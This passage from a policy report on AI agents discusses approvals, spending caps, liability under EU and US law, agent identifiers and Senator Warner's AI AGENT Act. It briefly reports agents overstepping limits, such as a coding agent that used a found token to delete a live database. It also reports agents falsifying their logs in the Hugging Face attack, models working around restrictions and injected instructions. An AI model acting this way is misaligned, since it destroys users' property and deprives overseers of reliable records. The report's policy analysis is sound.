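Approval is most useful when the action is hard to undo, the person knows something the agent doesn't, and requests are rare enough that the person will read them. In the hiring example, the owner could approve the advert's requirements, the list of people to reject, the job offer, and the first payment to a new account. Reviewing the rejection list once would replace dozens of separate prompts. The owner would also be more likely than the assistant to notice that it had ruled out a reliable former worker over a gap in her CV.

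This resembles the practice of X0PA, a recruitment software company in an IMDA case study. X0PA keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection and shows them the reasons for each ranking. It also trains them to expect the agent to make mistakes about unusual career paths. The case study doesn't measure how often recruiters disagree with the agent, so it is unclear how much these checks affect hiring decisions.

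The assistant can send the remaining messages without approval if its permissions limit the harm they could do. An assistant that can see only the advert, the applications and a list of free interview times can't reveal the previous worker's illness, even if it words a reply badly.

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short and clear and including the risk, because few people will read a long log. CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language. But if the same agent writes both the command and the explanation, it can get both wrong. For a wage payment, the approval screen should therefore show the bank's record of the amount and the account holder's name, not only the agent's summary. IMDA also recommends that software refuse an action when the person who should approve it can't be reached.

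### The same action in different contexts

Rules about actions are hard to write because the same kind of action can be trivial or grave. An agent may use the same command to delete a temporary file or the only copy of a long experiment. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a form submission, like a request for a restaurant table. The tip would have gone through if no forms needed approval, but requiring approval for every form would make a web agent tiresome to use.

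Lawmakers can add conditions to action rules. For example, they could require approval when a form goes to a public authority, a payment goes to a new recipient, or a file to be deleted has no backup. Software can reliably check some of these conditions, such as whether a payment recipient is new. Others need judgment, and each new condition brings back part of the classification problem that action rules were meant to avoid. Singapore's framework still includes the field of use among its risk factors.

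Agents that operate a web browser make the problem harder. When an agent pays through a payment service's software interface, the orchestration layer can read the amount and recipient before it sends the request. In a browser, the same payment is a click on a button, and the layer has to infer from the page what the click will do. A spending rule is more dependable when the bank or card company enforces it, because it doesn't have to infer the payment details.

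### Splitting a large action into small ones

An agent could also break a large action into parts that each fall below a limit. If the owner must approve payments above $500, the assistant could make 40 payments of $499 and spend $19,960 without asking. This could happen without any intent to avoid the limit, for example if a faulty invoice system sent the assistant 40 bills.

The usual remedy is a cumulative limit. A cap of $600 a week would apply whether the assistant made one payment or sixty. The cap should cover the whole shop, because otherwise an assistant that can start other agents might give each of them a separate $600 limit.

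Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses a version of this for its own payroll, according to IMDA. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin and specifies which employee records the agent may use. Separate secure hardware holds the salary and bank details, checks every action against these limits, and blocks anything outside them. Such a cap limits the total loss but would not by itself stop the agent from paying the right sum to the wrong worker.

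Information is harder to add up than money. Ten messages might each disclose a harmless fact about an applicant and together reveal her address and daily routine. Developers can limit how many records an agent opens or how many messages it sends, and the AEPD recommends automatic cut-offs for endless loops and mass access to data. These measures reduce the scale of a leak but don't detect which combinations of facts are dangerous. An agent can also divide its work between services that don't share records, so no single service has enough information to apply a cumulative limit.

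Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider catastrophic scenarios about agents overstated, because people can still restrict computing power, credit and access, and can shut systems down. That is a good argument for limits that the agent can't alter. But OpenAI's attempt to isolate its agents from one another failed in July 2026, so a regulator would need evidence that a limit holds when an agent tries to get round it, not just a description of the limit.

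### Keeping the agent useful

Strict limits can remove the reason for having an agent that works across services. According to IMDA, the pharmaceutical company MSD by default confines each agent built into a supplier's software to that supplier's own products. This limits how far mistakes can spread, but an assistant under the same rule couldn't take applications from a job site and put interviews in the shop's calendar.

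Some narrow agents still save a lot of work. Cyber Sierra, a software company, says its agents cut the time needed to answer a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. They search a company's documents and draft answers, so they don't need to pay anyone or open accounts. The figure is Cyber Sierra's own, and it is weak evidence of how much time agents would save on errands that depend on dealing with strangers.

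Delayed execution is a compromise for actions that can wait. The assistant prepares a payment or a batch of rejections, and the software holds it for a set time while the owner can still cancel. Many email programs already do this for a few seconds after the sender clicks "send". The shop's software could hold rejections until the next morning and a first payment to a new account for a day, but send interview confirmations at once.

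A delay does little harm when the payment isn't urgent, but it protects the shop only if someone checks the payment before the time runs out. The software also needs a default action for when nobody does. If the owner is on holiday, releasing the payment could send the wages to the wrong account, and cancelling it could leave the worker unpaid.

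## Who is responsible when several parties build and run an agent?

Suppose the shop's software releases a held payment while the owner is on holiday, and a worker's first wages go to a stranger's account. The model had misread a digit in the worker's email. The assistant's maker had set payments to go through if nobody objected, the payroll service didn't compare the name with the account, and the owner hadn't asked anyone to check. The model's developer, the assistant's maker, the payroll service and the owner could each have prevented the loss, and each can blame the others.

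Lawyers call the difficulty of assigning responsibility among several parties the "many hands" problem. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps between what model makers, system providers and deployers know.

### What each party knows and controls

| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How the model behaved in its own tests | Training and built-in refusals |
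| Assistant's maker | Which tools the assistant has and how it normally uses them | Permissions, approval requests and default settings |
| Payroll service | The shop's account and each payment order | Payment limits and checks on new recipients |
| Shop owner | What the job requires and what the old emails contain | The instruction, the connected accounts and how closely anyone checks |
| Job site | Its own rules and what each account does there | Identity checks and blocks |

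One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI makes both the GPT models and ChatGPT, while Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's model, as Schnurr notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026). A company that makes both the model and the assistant can trace a bad payment from the model's output to the tool call. If two companies share the work, each may need the other's records to do this.

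The job site did not help build the assistant and may have no contract with its maker, but the site's block changed what the assistant did next.

### Why passing information down the chain falls short

The AI Act relies mainly on disclosure to deal with knowledge being split among several companies. Makers of general-purpose models must give documentation to the companies that build on them, and providers of high-risk systems must give deployers instructions. Disclosure suits a component that behaves the same way wherever a manufacturer fits it. For example, a brake supplier can state how much force its brakes apply, and the car maker can test the finished car.

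An agent's risks may appear only after someone combines the model, the tools and the setting. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, cites a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt with Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. Together the models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. The experiment studied attackers who combine models on purpose, so it doesn't show how often ordinary combinations go wrong. But it shows that accurate reports on each model can miss a danger that the two create together.

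Some of the parties also have no contact with each other. Schnurr points out that an agent may connect to a web service only while it is running, so the service's operator may not know that it is part of a high-risk system. The provider could hardly have signed an agreement with that operator beforehand. When the shop owner's assistant moves from the job site to a classified-ads site, nobody in the chain is responsible for informing the new site.

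Incident reports have the same gaps. Under the Act, as Nugteren explains, makers of systemic-risk models report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Each company can describe only what its own logs record. If a model's tendency and a careless default setting together caused an incident, the model maker and the system provider would send their evidence to different authorities.

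Nugteren would assign responsibility according to what each party can see. Model makers would document how their models are known to interact with others and state where they had not tested this. System providers and deployers would be primarily responsible for testing in their own environments. That is reasonable for a bank with a testing department, but the shop owner, who sees the setting better than anyone, has no means of testing an agent in it. Nugteren works for Microsoft AI, which has an interest in who bears these duties.

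Schnurr proposes that requests for information should follow existing contracts. The provider of a high-risk system would ask its direct suppliers, and they would ask theirs. A supplier would owe cooperation only if it had a contract with the provider about that particular system, and it could rule out high-risk uses in its terms. A weather website, for example, would not have to answer questions about recruitment software. But the scheme would also not cover any service that the agent finds for itself. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared, and large suppliers would benefit from a narrow duty.

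### How a user can become a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act decides when responsibility for a high-risk system moves to somebody else. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Under Article 25(1), a company or person takes on the provider's duties by doing any of the following:

- putting their own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market;
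- substantially modifying such a system, if it stays high-risk;
- changing the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but Article 25(2) requires it to cooperate with the new provider. Under the amended text, this includes supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, where relevant. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one.

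Whether the shop owner becomes a provider depends largely on how the maker described the assistant. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) argue that a general purpose alone never makes a system high-risk, so a business that uses a generic agent in employment becomes the provider. They add that the rule on changed purposes would be pointless if every general-purpose system were already high-risk.

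Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, published a month later, a broadly marketed assistant without consistent limits is high-risk from the start. The maker would then remain the provider, and the owner would be a deployer. The rule on changed purposes would still matter for assistants with a narrower description. Combining the draft with Article 25 gives roughly these results:

| How the maker describes the assistant | Provider once it ranks applicants | Does the maker owe the owner cooperation under Article 25(2)? |
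|---|---|---|
| Handles anything a small business needs | The maker | The question does not arise, because the maker has the provider's duties |
| Handles letters, bookings and purchases, with no mention of hiring | Probably the owner | Yes |
| The same, with a clear ban on high-risk uses such as assessing applicants | Probably the owner | No |

The last row is the best outcome for the maker and the worst for the owner. A shop with three employees would have to carry out a risk-management process and a conformity assessment for software it can't inspect, and the company that can inspect it would not have to help. The exception sensibly spares makers from having to assist every customer who ignores a plain warning, but it fits badly when the customer asked only for a worker and the assistant ranked people without being asked to.

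It is also unclear whether typing a request changes a system's purpose at all. The Act defines intended purpose by the provider's own documents, and the owner's message doesn't change those. Hacker and Holweg reply that Article 25 makes the deployer's purpose decisive in these cases. Their reading gives the rule a practical effect, but it would also mean that a single request from a shop owner changes the owner's legal status. It might be more workable to distinguish a single request from a lasting arrangement, such as an employer setting up a general assistant to screen every application, but the Act doesn't make that distinction.

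The Commission said in May 2026 that it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that would explain the three situations in more detail. Its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists planned guidance on substantial modification. The Commission does not appear to have published the Article 25 guidelines as of early December 2026.

### Duties for the model or for the software around it

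A new provider also needs information from the company that trained the model. For example, the high-risk rules set standards for training data, which the shop owner and the assistant's maker may never have seen. Hacker and Holweg report that negotiators removed model makers from the cooperation duty in Article 25(2), and propose putting them back.

The 2026 amendment only partly does this. Article 25(2) still addresses the original provider of the AI system. Article 25(4), which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, now names suppliers of AI models. That helps an agent builder who buys access to a model, but it is unlikely to help a shop owner, who may not know which model the assistant uses and has no contract with its maker.

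Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, the software that breaks up the task, assigns the parts, and controls when a person is consulted and what happens after a failure. Two companies can put the same model inside different orchestration layers, so checking the model once doesn't cover both. They also argue that an agent used by many businesses is cheaper to check at its source than at each business. Their example is a "person evaluator" that employers, universities and hospitals could all plug into their own systems.

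The rules for models can fail to cover such agents, because a builder could combine several small models, each below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, into an agent with wide powers. The rules for uses can also fail to cover them. Hacker and Holweg imagine a coding agent that writes and installs security updates on laptops around the world. A mistake could affect a huge number of people, but installing updates isn't an Annex III use. Under current Commission guidance, adding tools and orchestration normally doesn't make the builder a model provider.

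Hacker and Holweg also set out the contrary case, that most of the risk comes from the model. An agent uses abilities the model already has, and makers of systemic-risk models must already assess and reduce the resulting risks. A second set of duties would repeat some of this work and fall on many small companies that build agents with bought models. Other laws cover part of the remaining risk, including the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main cybersecurity duties for digital products apply from December 2027. On balance, they see no major urgency for reform, but for agents in high-risk settings they ask for reviews at compulsory intervals, with a written record of each.

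The evidence on current agents supports duties for both model makers and agent builders. To address Claude's tendency to work around restrictions, Anthropic changed the model's training, which no agent builder could have done. But GPT-5.3 Codex was safer, though less useful, with different software around it. A regulator could use incident data to tell whether a problem comes from the model or from how a builder set it up. If the same model opens forbidden accounts in ten companies' assistants, its maker should have to fix it. If this happens in only one company's assistant, the builder's instructions or permissions are the more likely cause. Builders would need to share their incidents to make this comparison possible, and a system of bilateral contracts gives them little reason to do so.

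### Negligence

When someone suffers a loss, the courts may have to divide responsibility whether or not a regulator has done so. In a negligence claim, the injured party generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI systems strain tort law, the law of civil wrongs, because they can act in ways that their developers and deployers neither programmed nor entirely foresaw. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* says tort law traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and the harmful outcome. That is too strong for negligence, since a driver who crashes while looking at a phone is liable without having intended the crash. The claimant also doesn't have to show that anyone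 foresaw the exact sequence of events. A maker that gives an agent a payment card can foresee that some payments will go wrong, even if it can't predict which.

Causation looks harder to establish. In April 2026, a coding agent from the company Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. As Brinsa recounts in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor had built the agent, PocketOS had left the token within its reach, and the cloud provider's system had accepted the command. A court could find one or more of them careless, or decide that each had behaved as most of its competitors did.

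### Defective products

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive treats software and AI as products, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*. If several companies contributed to the same damage, the claimant can recover the whole amount from any one of them, as Agent Liability EU explains. The company that pays can then pursue the others for their shares, so the victim doesn't have to wait for the companies to settle who owes what.

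The directive would still do little for the people in the hiring example, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not for purely financial loss. Neither the shop's missing wages nor a rejected applicant's lost job would qualify. In the United States, product liability developed around physical goods, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that software-based agents complicate its use.

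Starting with the producer makes economic sense. Lawfare calls the developer of an agent or AI system the "least cost avoider" because it chooses the design and safeguards and can spread their cost through its prices. British law on self-driving cars follows a similar principle. According to the think tank interface, it holds the manufacturer or software developer responsible for offences that result from the way the vehicle drives itself, and protects a user who has no effective control. The think tank would grade AI agents by autonomy in the same way, shifting liability to the maker as the user's control shrinks.

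The comparison with cars works for an assistant whose maker alone decides which tools it can use. It works less well if the owner can connect any account and turn off every approval step, because a car buyer can't usually rebuild the steering. A court would need to know who chose each permission as well as how autonomous the product was.

### Whose agent is it?

In agency law, one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) in dealings with third parties. The principal is responsible for acts it authorised, acts it led the third party to believe it had authorised, and acts it approved afterwards. If a recruiter promises an applicant a job on a shop's behalf, these rules determine whether the shop must honour the promise.

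An AI agent is not a legal person. PYMNTS, reporting an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, expects courts to ask whether the company or person who deployed the system authorised its conduct. A human agent who exceeds their instructions may have to pay personally, but software has no money and nobody can sue it, so someone else has to bear the cost of its unauthorised acts.

PYMNTS also describes a discrimination case against Workday, a company that sells personnel software. A court let the claims go ahead on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it, which could make Workday directly liable. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. If the theory succeeds, a rejected applicant might be able to sue the maker of the shop owner's assistant as well as the shop. The maker could respond that Workday sells a product for screening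 applicants, while the shop owner used a general assistant for that purpose without telling the maker.

Agency law also works best with one principal and one agent. Srinivasan (2026) criticises recent scholarship for assuming this arrangement. The shop owner's assistant follows both the owner's request and its maker's standing instructions, and it may hand the advert to a writing agent from another company. If that agent invents a benefit the shop doesn't offer, it is hard to tell on whose authority it was acting.

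### Does a contract made by an agent bind its user?

An AI agent can usually make a contract that binds the party deploying it. The EU's E-Commerce Directive requires member states to allow contracts by electronic means, and the United Nations convention on electronic communications accepts contracts made by automated systems even if no person reviewed each step. Hacker and Holweg conclude that national laws can already attribute an electronic agent's statements to the party that deploys it. They find that those laws differ more on mistakes and on acts beyond the agent's authority.

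In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a customer misleading information about bereavement fares. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website. The case concerned a chatbot's wrong answer and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but its reasoning would also make it difficult for a business to deny responsibility for an agent it provides to customers.

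Suppose the shop owner tells the assistant to offer no more than $18 an hour, but it offers an applicant $22. Hacker and Holweg would normally hold the shop to the offer, because the applicant couldn't see the limit. The offer would not bind the shop if the applicant knew, or should have known, that the assistant had exceeded its authority. Holding the shop to the offer gives the owner a reason to choose a careful assistant and protects an applicant who may already have resigned from another job.

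They would add a "traffic light" that shows people, and other companies' software, what an agent may agree to. For example, an airline's chatbot might be allowed to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant discounts, so any discount it promised would be void. They also want the law to list deals that no agent may make alone, such as selling a firm's core assets or making commitments above a set value (for example, €1 million). The list would prevent some ruinous mistakes by large companies, but it would not help a small shop whose AI assistant hired three people by accident.

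Terms of service also raise the question of whether an agent's actions bind its user. When the assistant clicks "I agree" at the job site, the owner may never see the rule against second accounts. Frankfurt Kurnit says it is unsettled whether a consumer whose agent encounters such terms has received notice and given informed consent. The job site can't rely on its own rules if the terms don't bind the user, but if they do, people will owe obligations that no human has read. Binding a business that chose to use an agent seems fair, but a parent looking for a babysitter has a stronger case for protection against unusual terms.

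### Blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan explains. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has also refused to treat agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa.

Under AB 316, the claimant must still prove the rest of the case, and a company can still dispute that its conduct caused the loss or that the harm was foreseeable. In the wage example, the law would stop the assistant's maker from blaming the assistant, but not from blaming the model maker, the payroll service or the owner.

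### The Hugging Face attack in court and in Congress

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). A ruling could do much to clarify what care a developer owes to outsiders while it tests a model. It would probably reveal less about how to divide responsibility, because OpenAI both made the model and ran the agents, with no separate agent builder or customer to share the blame.

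The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but experts doubt that US law covers agents that go rogue, as Stanciuc reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (2026). Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. One such gap is in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, which is largely about intentional access to computers without authorisation. A developer whose agent breaks into a system may not have intended it to.

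A US Senate subcommittee discussed the problem on 30 September 2026. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy planned an AI Agent Accountability Act, with civil and criminal penalties for developers whose agents are responsible for hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the hacking law. He also recommended strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for serious physical injury or death linked to an AI-related cyber incident. These ideas respond to incidents like the one at Hugging Face and would not help a shop whose assistant paid the wrong person.

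The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for legislation and a debate that now includes harm during testing and before commercial release. The Product Liability Directive applies to products on the market, so it would probably not cover an internal prototype that attacked another company. The victim would have to rely mainly on national negligence law, which differs between member states.

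### Liability compared with rules made in advance

For agents that can do thousands of different things, liability has a considerable advantage over rules that list regulated uses. If an agent misdirects wages, a court can ask who lost money and who should have prevented it, without deciding whether the agent was recruitment software or payment software. Liability also lets companies choose their own precautions, and they know their products better than a legislator does.

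But a claim can succeed only if somebody can trace the cause of the harm. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a failed task in only 53.5% of cases, and the decisive step in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the failures and were uncertain about 15% to 30% of them. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so current ones may do better. But the researchers had the full logs, which a shop owner suing four companies would not have at the start.

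The harm must also be large enough to justify a claim. Suppose the faulty update misdirected $300 at each of two million shops, and a $20 million repair would have prevented this. If only one shop in a hundred sues and wins, the maker pays $6 million in damages, so it saves money by leaving the fault in place. A class action or a suit by a state could change that, but some victims never learn that they have a claim, such as an applicant whom the assistant wrongly rejected and who sees an ordinary rejection email.

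A defendant who is found liable may be unable to pay. A start-up with $200,000 in assets has little more to lose from a $5 million accident than from a $200,000 one. Letting the victim recover everything from a wealthier company in the chain helps, but a model maker that expects to pay for its customers' mistakes may refuse to supply small builders. Compulsory insurance, as for cars, would spread the risk more widely, but insurers would need loss records to set prices, and these barely exist for agents.

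Some rules set in advance would make liability work better without requiring agents to be classified by sector. A law could require records and insurance for any agent that can spend money or make contracts. The proposed AI AGENT Act in the United States includes part of this. According to The Regulatory Review, it would require covered agents to keep records of their actions and to work under documented, limited authorisation that the user can revoke. The records must be stored where the agent can't edit them, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified their logs.

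## How can a website or a person tell whose agent they are dealing with?

A rejected applicant who wants to sue has to know whom to sue. In the hiring example, the job site gets a new account in a shop's name, and the applicants get emails signed by the shop. They can't tell whether a person or an agent is writing, whether the shop is involved, or what the writer is authorized to agree to. A fraudster collecting identity papers could open the same account and send the same emails.

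Websites get one clue from the user-agent string, a short line of text that a browser sends with each request to name the software making it. An agent's maker can use this line to announce the agent, but it can also leave the agent out or copy the line that an ordinary browser sends, and the website has no way to check whether the line is accurate.

### How an agent identifier would work

Chan, Kolt and colleagues proposed a more reliable method in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). They would give each running instance of an AI system, even a single chat session, an identifier that anyone dealing with the instance could use to look up information about it. Aviation has similar identifiers, which pick out one particular Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of its type. They thought identifiers were most warranted for systems that make payments or contact real people, and the shop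 owner's assistant does both.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats identifiers as one part of a wider set of shared systems outside the agent. It compares these systems to HTTPS, the protocol that lets a browser check which website it has reached. One purpose of the systems is to tie an agent's actions to a person or company that can be held responsible for them.

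For the hiring example, an agent identifier might work like this:

1. **Issue.** The assistant's maker, or an independent registrar, creates a digital credential and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the issuer can produce it.
2. **Link to a responsible person.** The issuer confirms who the owner is, perhaps against a company register, and records that this assistant acts for the shop.
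3. **Permissions.** The owner decides what the credential covers, such as posting adverts and arranging interviews until 31 March, but not making job offers.
4. **Checking.** The job site sends the assistant a random number, and the assistant's software signs it with its own key. This shows that the assistant holds the credential and hasn't just copied it from somewhere. The site then checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date and the permissions.
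5. **Withdrawal.** If the owner cancels the authority, the issuer adds the credential to a list of withdrawn ones, and the site refuses the assistant's next request.

Withdrawal works only if the site checks the list. If the site checks only at login, the assistant could keep acting for days after its owner has cancelled its authority. Issuers could limit this by making each credential expire after an hour, but the assistant would then need 24 new ones a day, and an outage at the issuer would stop it from working.

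An applicant can't check a digital signature by hand, so a mail program would have to do it and display a line such as "AI agent for Corner Shop; may arrange interviews; may not make offers". This line would also serve as the "traffic light" that Hacker and Holweg want for contracts.

A valid identifier shows who is behind an agent, but not how the agent will behave. If an assistant follows an instruction that a stranger hid in a job application, its credential is still genuine. An agent can also present no credential at all. The model that invented people to pressure a software maintainer in July 2026 would have been very unlikely to give those accounts credentials naming its operator. Credentials would have helped the maintainer only if the project had treated accounts without them more cautiously.

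### The state of technical standards

The United States has begun work on standards for this. In February 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on applying existing identity and authorisation standards to software agents. The centre was seeking comments on a possible project, and nobody has to follow the paper.

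Under a June 2026 draft of the AI AGENT Act, a bill now in the Senate, NIST would have 180 days to identify open protocols, or to write model standards if none exist. These would cover credentials with limited scope, checks on an agent's identity and registration, and immediate withdrawal. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that NIST could draw on work by existing bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's basic protocols.

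### The EU's duty to disclose

EU law already requires a simpler kind of disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. This doesn't apply if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission confirms in its guidance on agents that Article 50 applies to agents intended to interact with people.

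The guidance doesn't mention people whom an agent contacts on a user's behalf. The article's wording probably covers them, because it protects the "natural persons concerned" and doesn't require them to be users of the system. A job applicant who exchanges emails with the shop owner's AI assistant is interacting with it, and a polite message about interview times doesn't make it obvious that the sender is an AI.

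The result could depend on what the maker intended. A company that advertises its assistant as able to answer a shop's mail intends it to deal with strangers. A company that sells a drafting tool could say it expected the owner to read and send every letter, so the applicant would be corresponding with the owner. The same product may allow both uses, and the owner may switch between them with a single setting.

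Even where the duty applies, the applicant gets an answer to only the first question. Someone who reads "I am an AI assistant" still doesn't know whether the shop exists or what the assistant is authorized to promise. The duty also falls on the provider, so it doesn't stop an owner from deleting the notice before a message goes out. And because the duty is meant to protect people, it probably doesn't help the job site when the assistant fills in a registration form that only software will process.

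### A right to send an agent

The AI AGENT Act would give users a right to be represented by an agent and make identification a condition of using that right. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a draft for comment (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*, 2026). He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, without co-sponsors, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026).

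Davis Wright Tremaine lists four main parts of the introduced bill: a right to delegate, a duty on platforms to admit registered agents, duties that agents owe their users, and a register run by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The detailed rules are in the June draft, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), though some may have changed before the bill was introduced or may change in committee.

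The draft would require large platforms to maintain an interface through which agents can shop, post, and change account settings on the same terms as the users who expressly authorised them. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. Smaller platforms, such as a job site with two million users, could still refuse every agent.

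"On the same terms" also limits the agent. The draft gives it no greater access than its user has, so if a large job site allows each business one account, the same limit applies to the shop owner's assistant. The draft would let the site block the assistant for opening a second account.

Before an agent could use the interface, its provider would have to register with the FTC. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't make clear whether the agent may operate in the meantime. If so, a dishonest provider could have up to six months of access to people's accounts before anyone examined the registration.

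Warner's office expects the register to keep out malicious apps. Its *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* cites "This Is Your Digital Life", the app behind the Cambridge Analytica scandal, as an example. But that app collected its data through Facebook's own interface for outside developers, and a register that relied on a provider's own statements might have admitted it.

A platform could turn away an agent if its provider hadn't registered, if it repeatedly facilitated fraud, or if its user had withdrawn consent. It could also refuse an agent that failed the platform's published security standards. It would then have to report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, and the provider could appeal. Platforms could charge for heavy use, such as an agent checking a price thousands of times an hour, in proportion to the cost and risk.

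The draft would require platforms to give competing providers complete documentation of their interfaces within 120 days of enactment, but NIST would have 180 days to identify the standards. A platform that met its deadline might have to rebuild its interface two months later.

### Whom the agent must be loyal to

*A Framework for America's AI Future* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes the agent's obligations as a "duty of loyalty" to the user. Under the draft, an agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with ordinary care and may use personal data only for the task. It needs the user's specific permission to hand work to another company's agent, which then owes the user the same duties. No contract can waive these requirements, and the FTC would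 count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

Suppose two job sites charge the shop $40 and $50 for an advert, and the second pays the assistant's maker a $10 commission. If the sites are equally good, choosing the second would breach the duty. But if the second site attracts slightly more experienced applicants, the choice could be loyal, and an investigator would struggle to tell whether the assistant made it for the applicants or for the commission. According to the explanation from Warner's office, such commissions would be allowed as long as the agent doesn't put the user's interests second.

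In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) considers an agent's loyalty to its user one of the draft's main difficulties. People choose products for reasons that can conflict, such as price, status and ethics, and an agent may have to guess how a user weighs them. A mistaken guess could look just like favouritism. She also doubts that anyone can yet verify loyalty, because that would require reliable records of what an agent did and why, and developers can't reliably explain an agent's reasoning.

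That objection is strongest against the ban on self-dealing, where motive matters, and weaker against the rest of the draft, which requires records of actions but not of reasons. The shop owner doesn't need the assistant's reasoning to show that it paid $500 for an advert after being told to spend no more than $100. Goodman herself doesn't think the missing technology rules out a law, since a law can push companies to develop it if the government can enforce the law.

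Goodman is less confident about that capacity. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss members of independent agencies, and she thinks the register in particular may depend on the FTC being more independent than it now is. An official who decides which agents may enter the largest platforms could favour some companies over others. She adds that the EU has struggled to make Apple and Meta open their systems to competitors under its Digital Markets Act, which takes a similar approach.

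The draft also leaves a gap for the people and websites an agent deals with, because the agent owes loyalty to its user and nothing comparable to the applicants or the job site. If the assistant falsely tells applicants that the shop has no other candidates, to hurry them into accepting, it may be serving the owner well. The lie would breach the duty of loyalty only if it also harmed the owner or went against what the owner could reasonably expect. Other laws on deception would apply to a human recruiter and might apply to the shop, but the draft adds little to them.

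S. 5051 leaves part of this problem to an interagency group, which would develop proposals to protect businesses and the government from agents that act because of fraud, misuse or genuine mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. Its example is an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" that chooses one far more expensive than the user expected.

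### Can a website refuse an agent?

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in court over this since November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser whose optional agent, the Assistant, can shop for the user. Amazon complained that Perplexity did not disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf and refused to stop when asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

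The user-agent string was central to the dispute. Perplexity chose not to send a string showing that an agent was active, because Amazon could have used it to block the agent. The companies also disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first identified and blocked the Assistant.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the federal hacking law) and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the customers' permission did not matter to the district court because Amazon had not given its own. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August.

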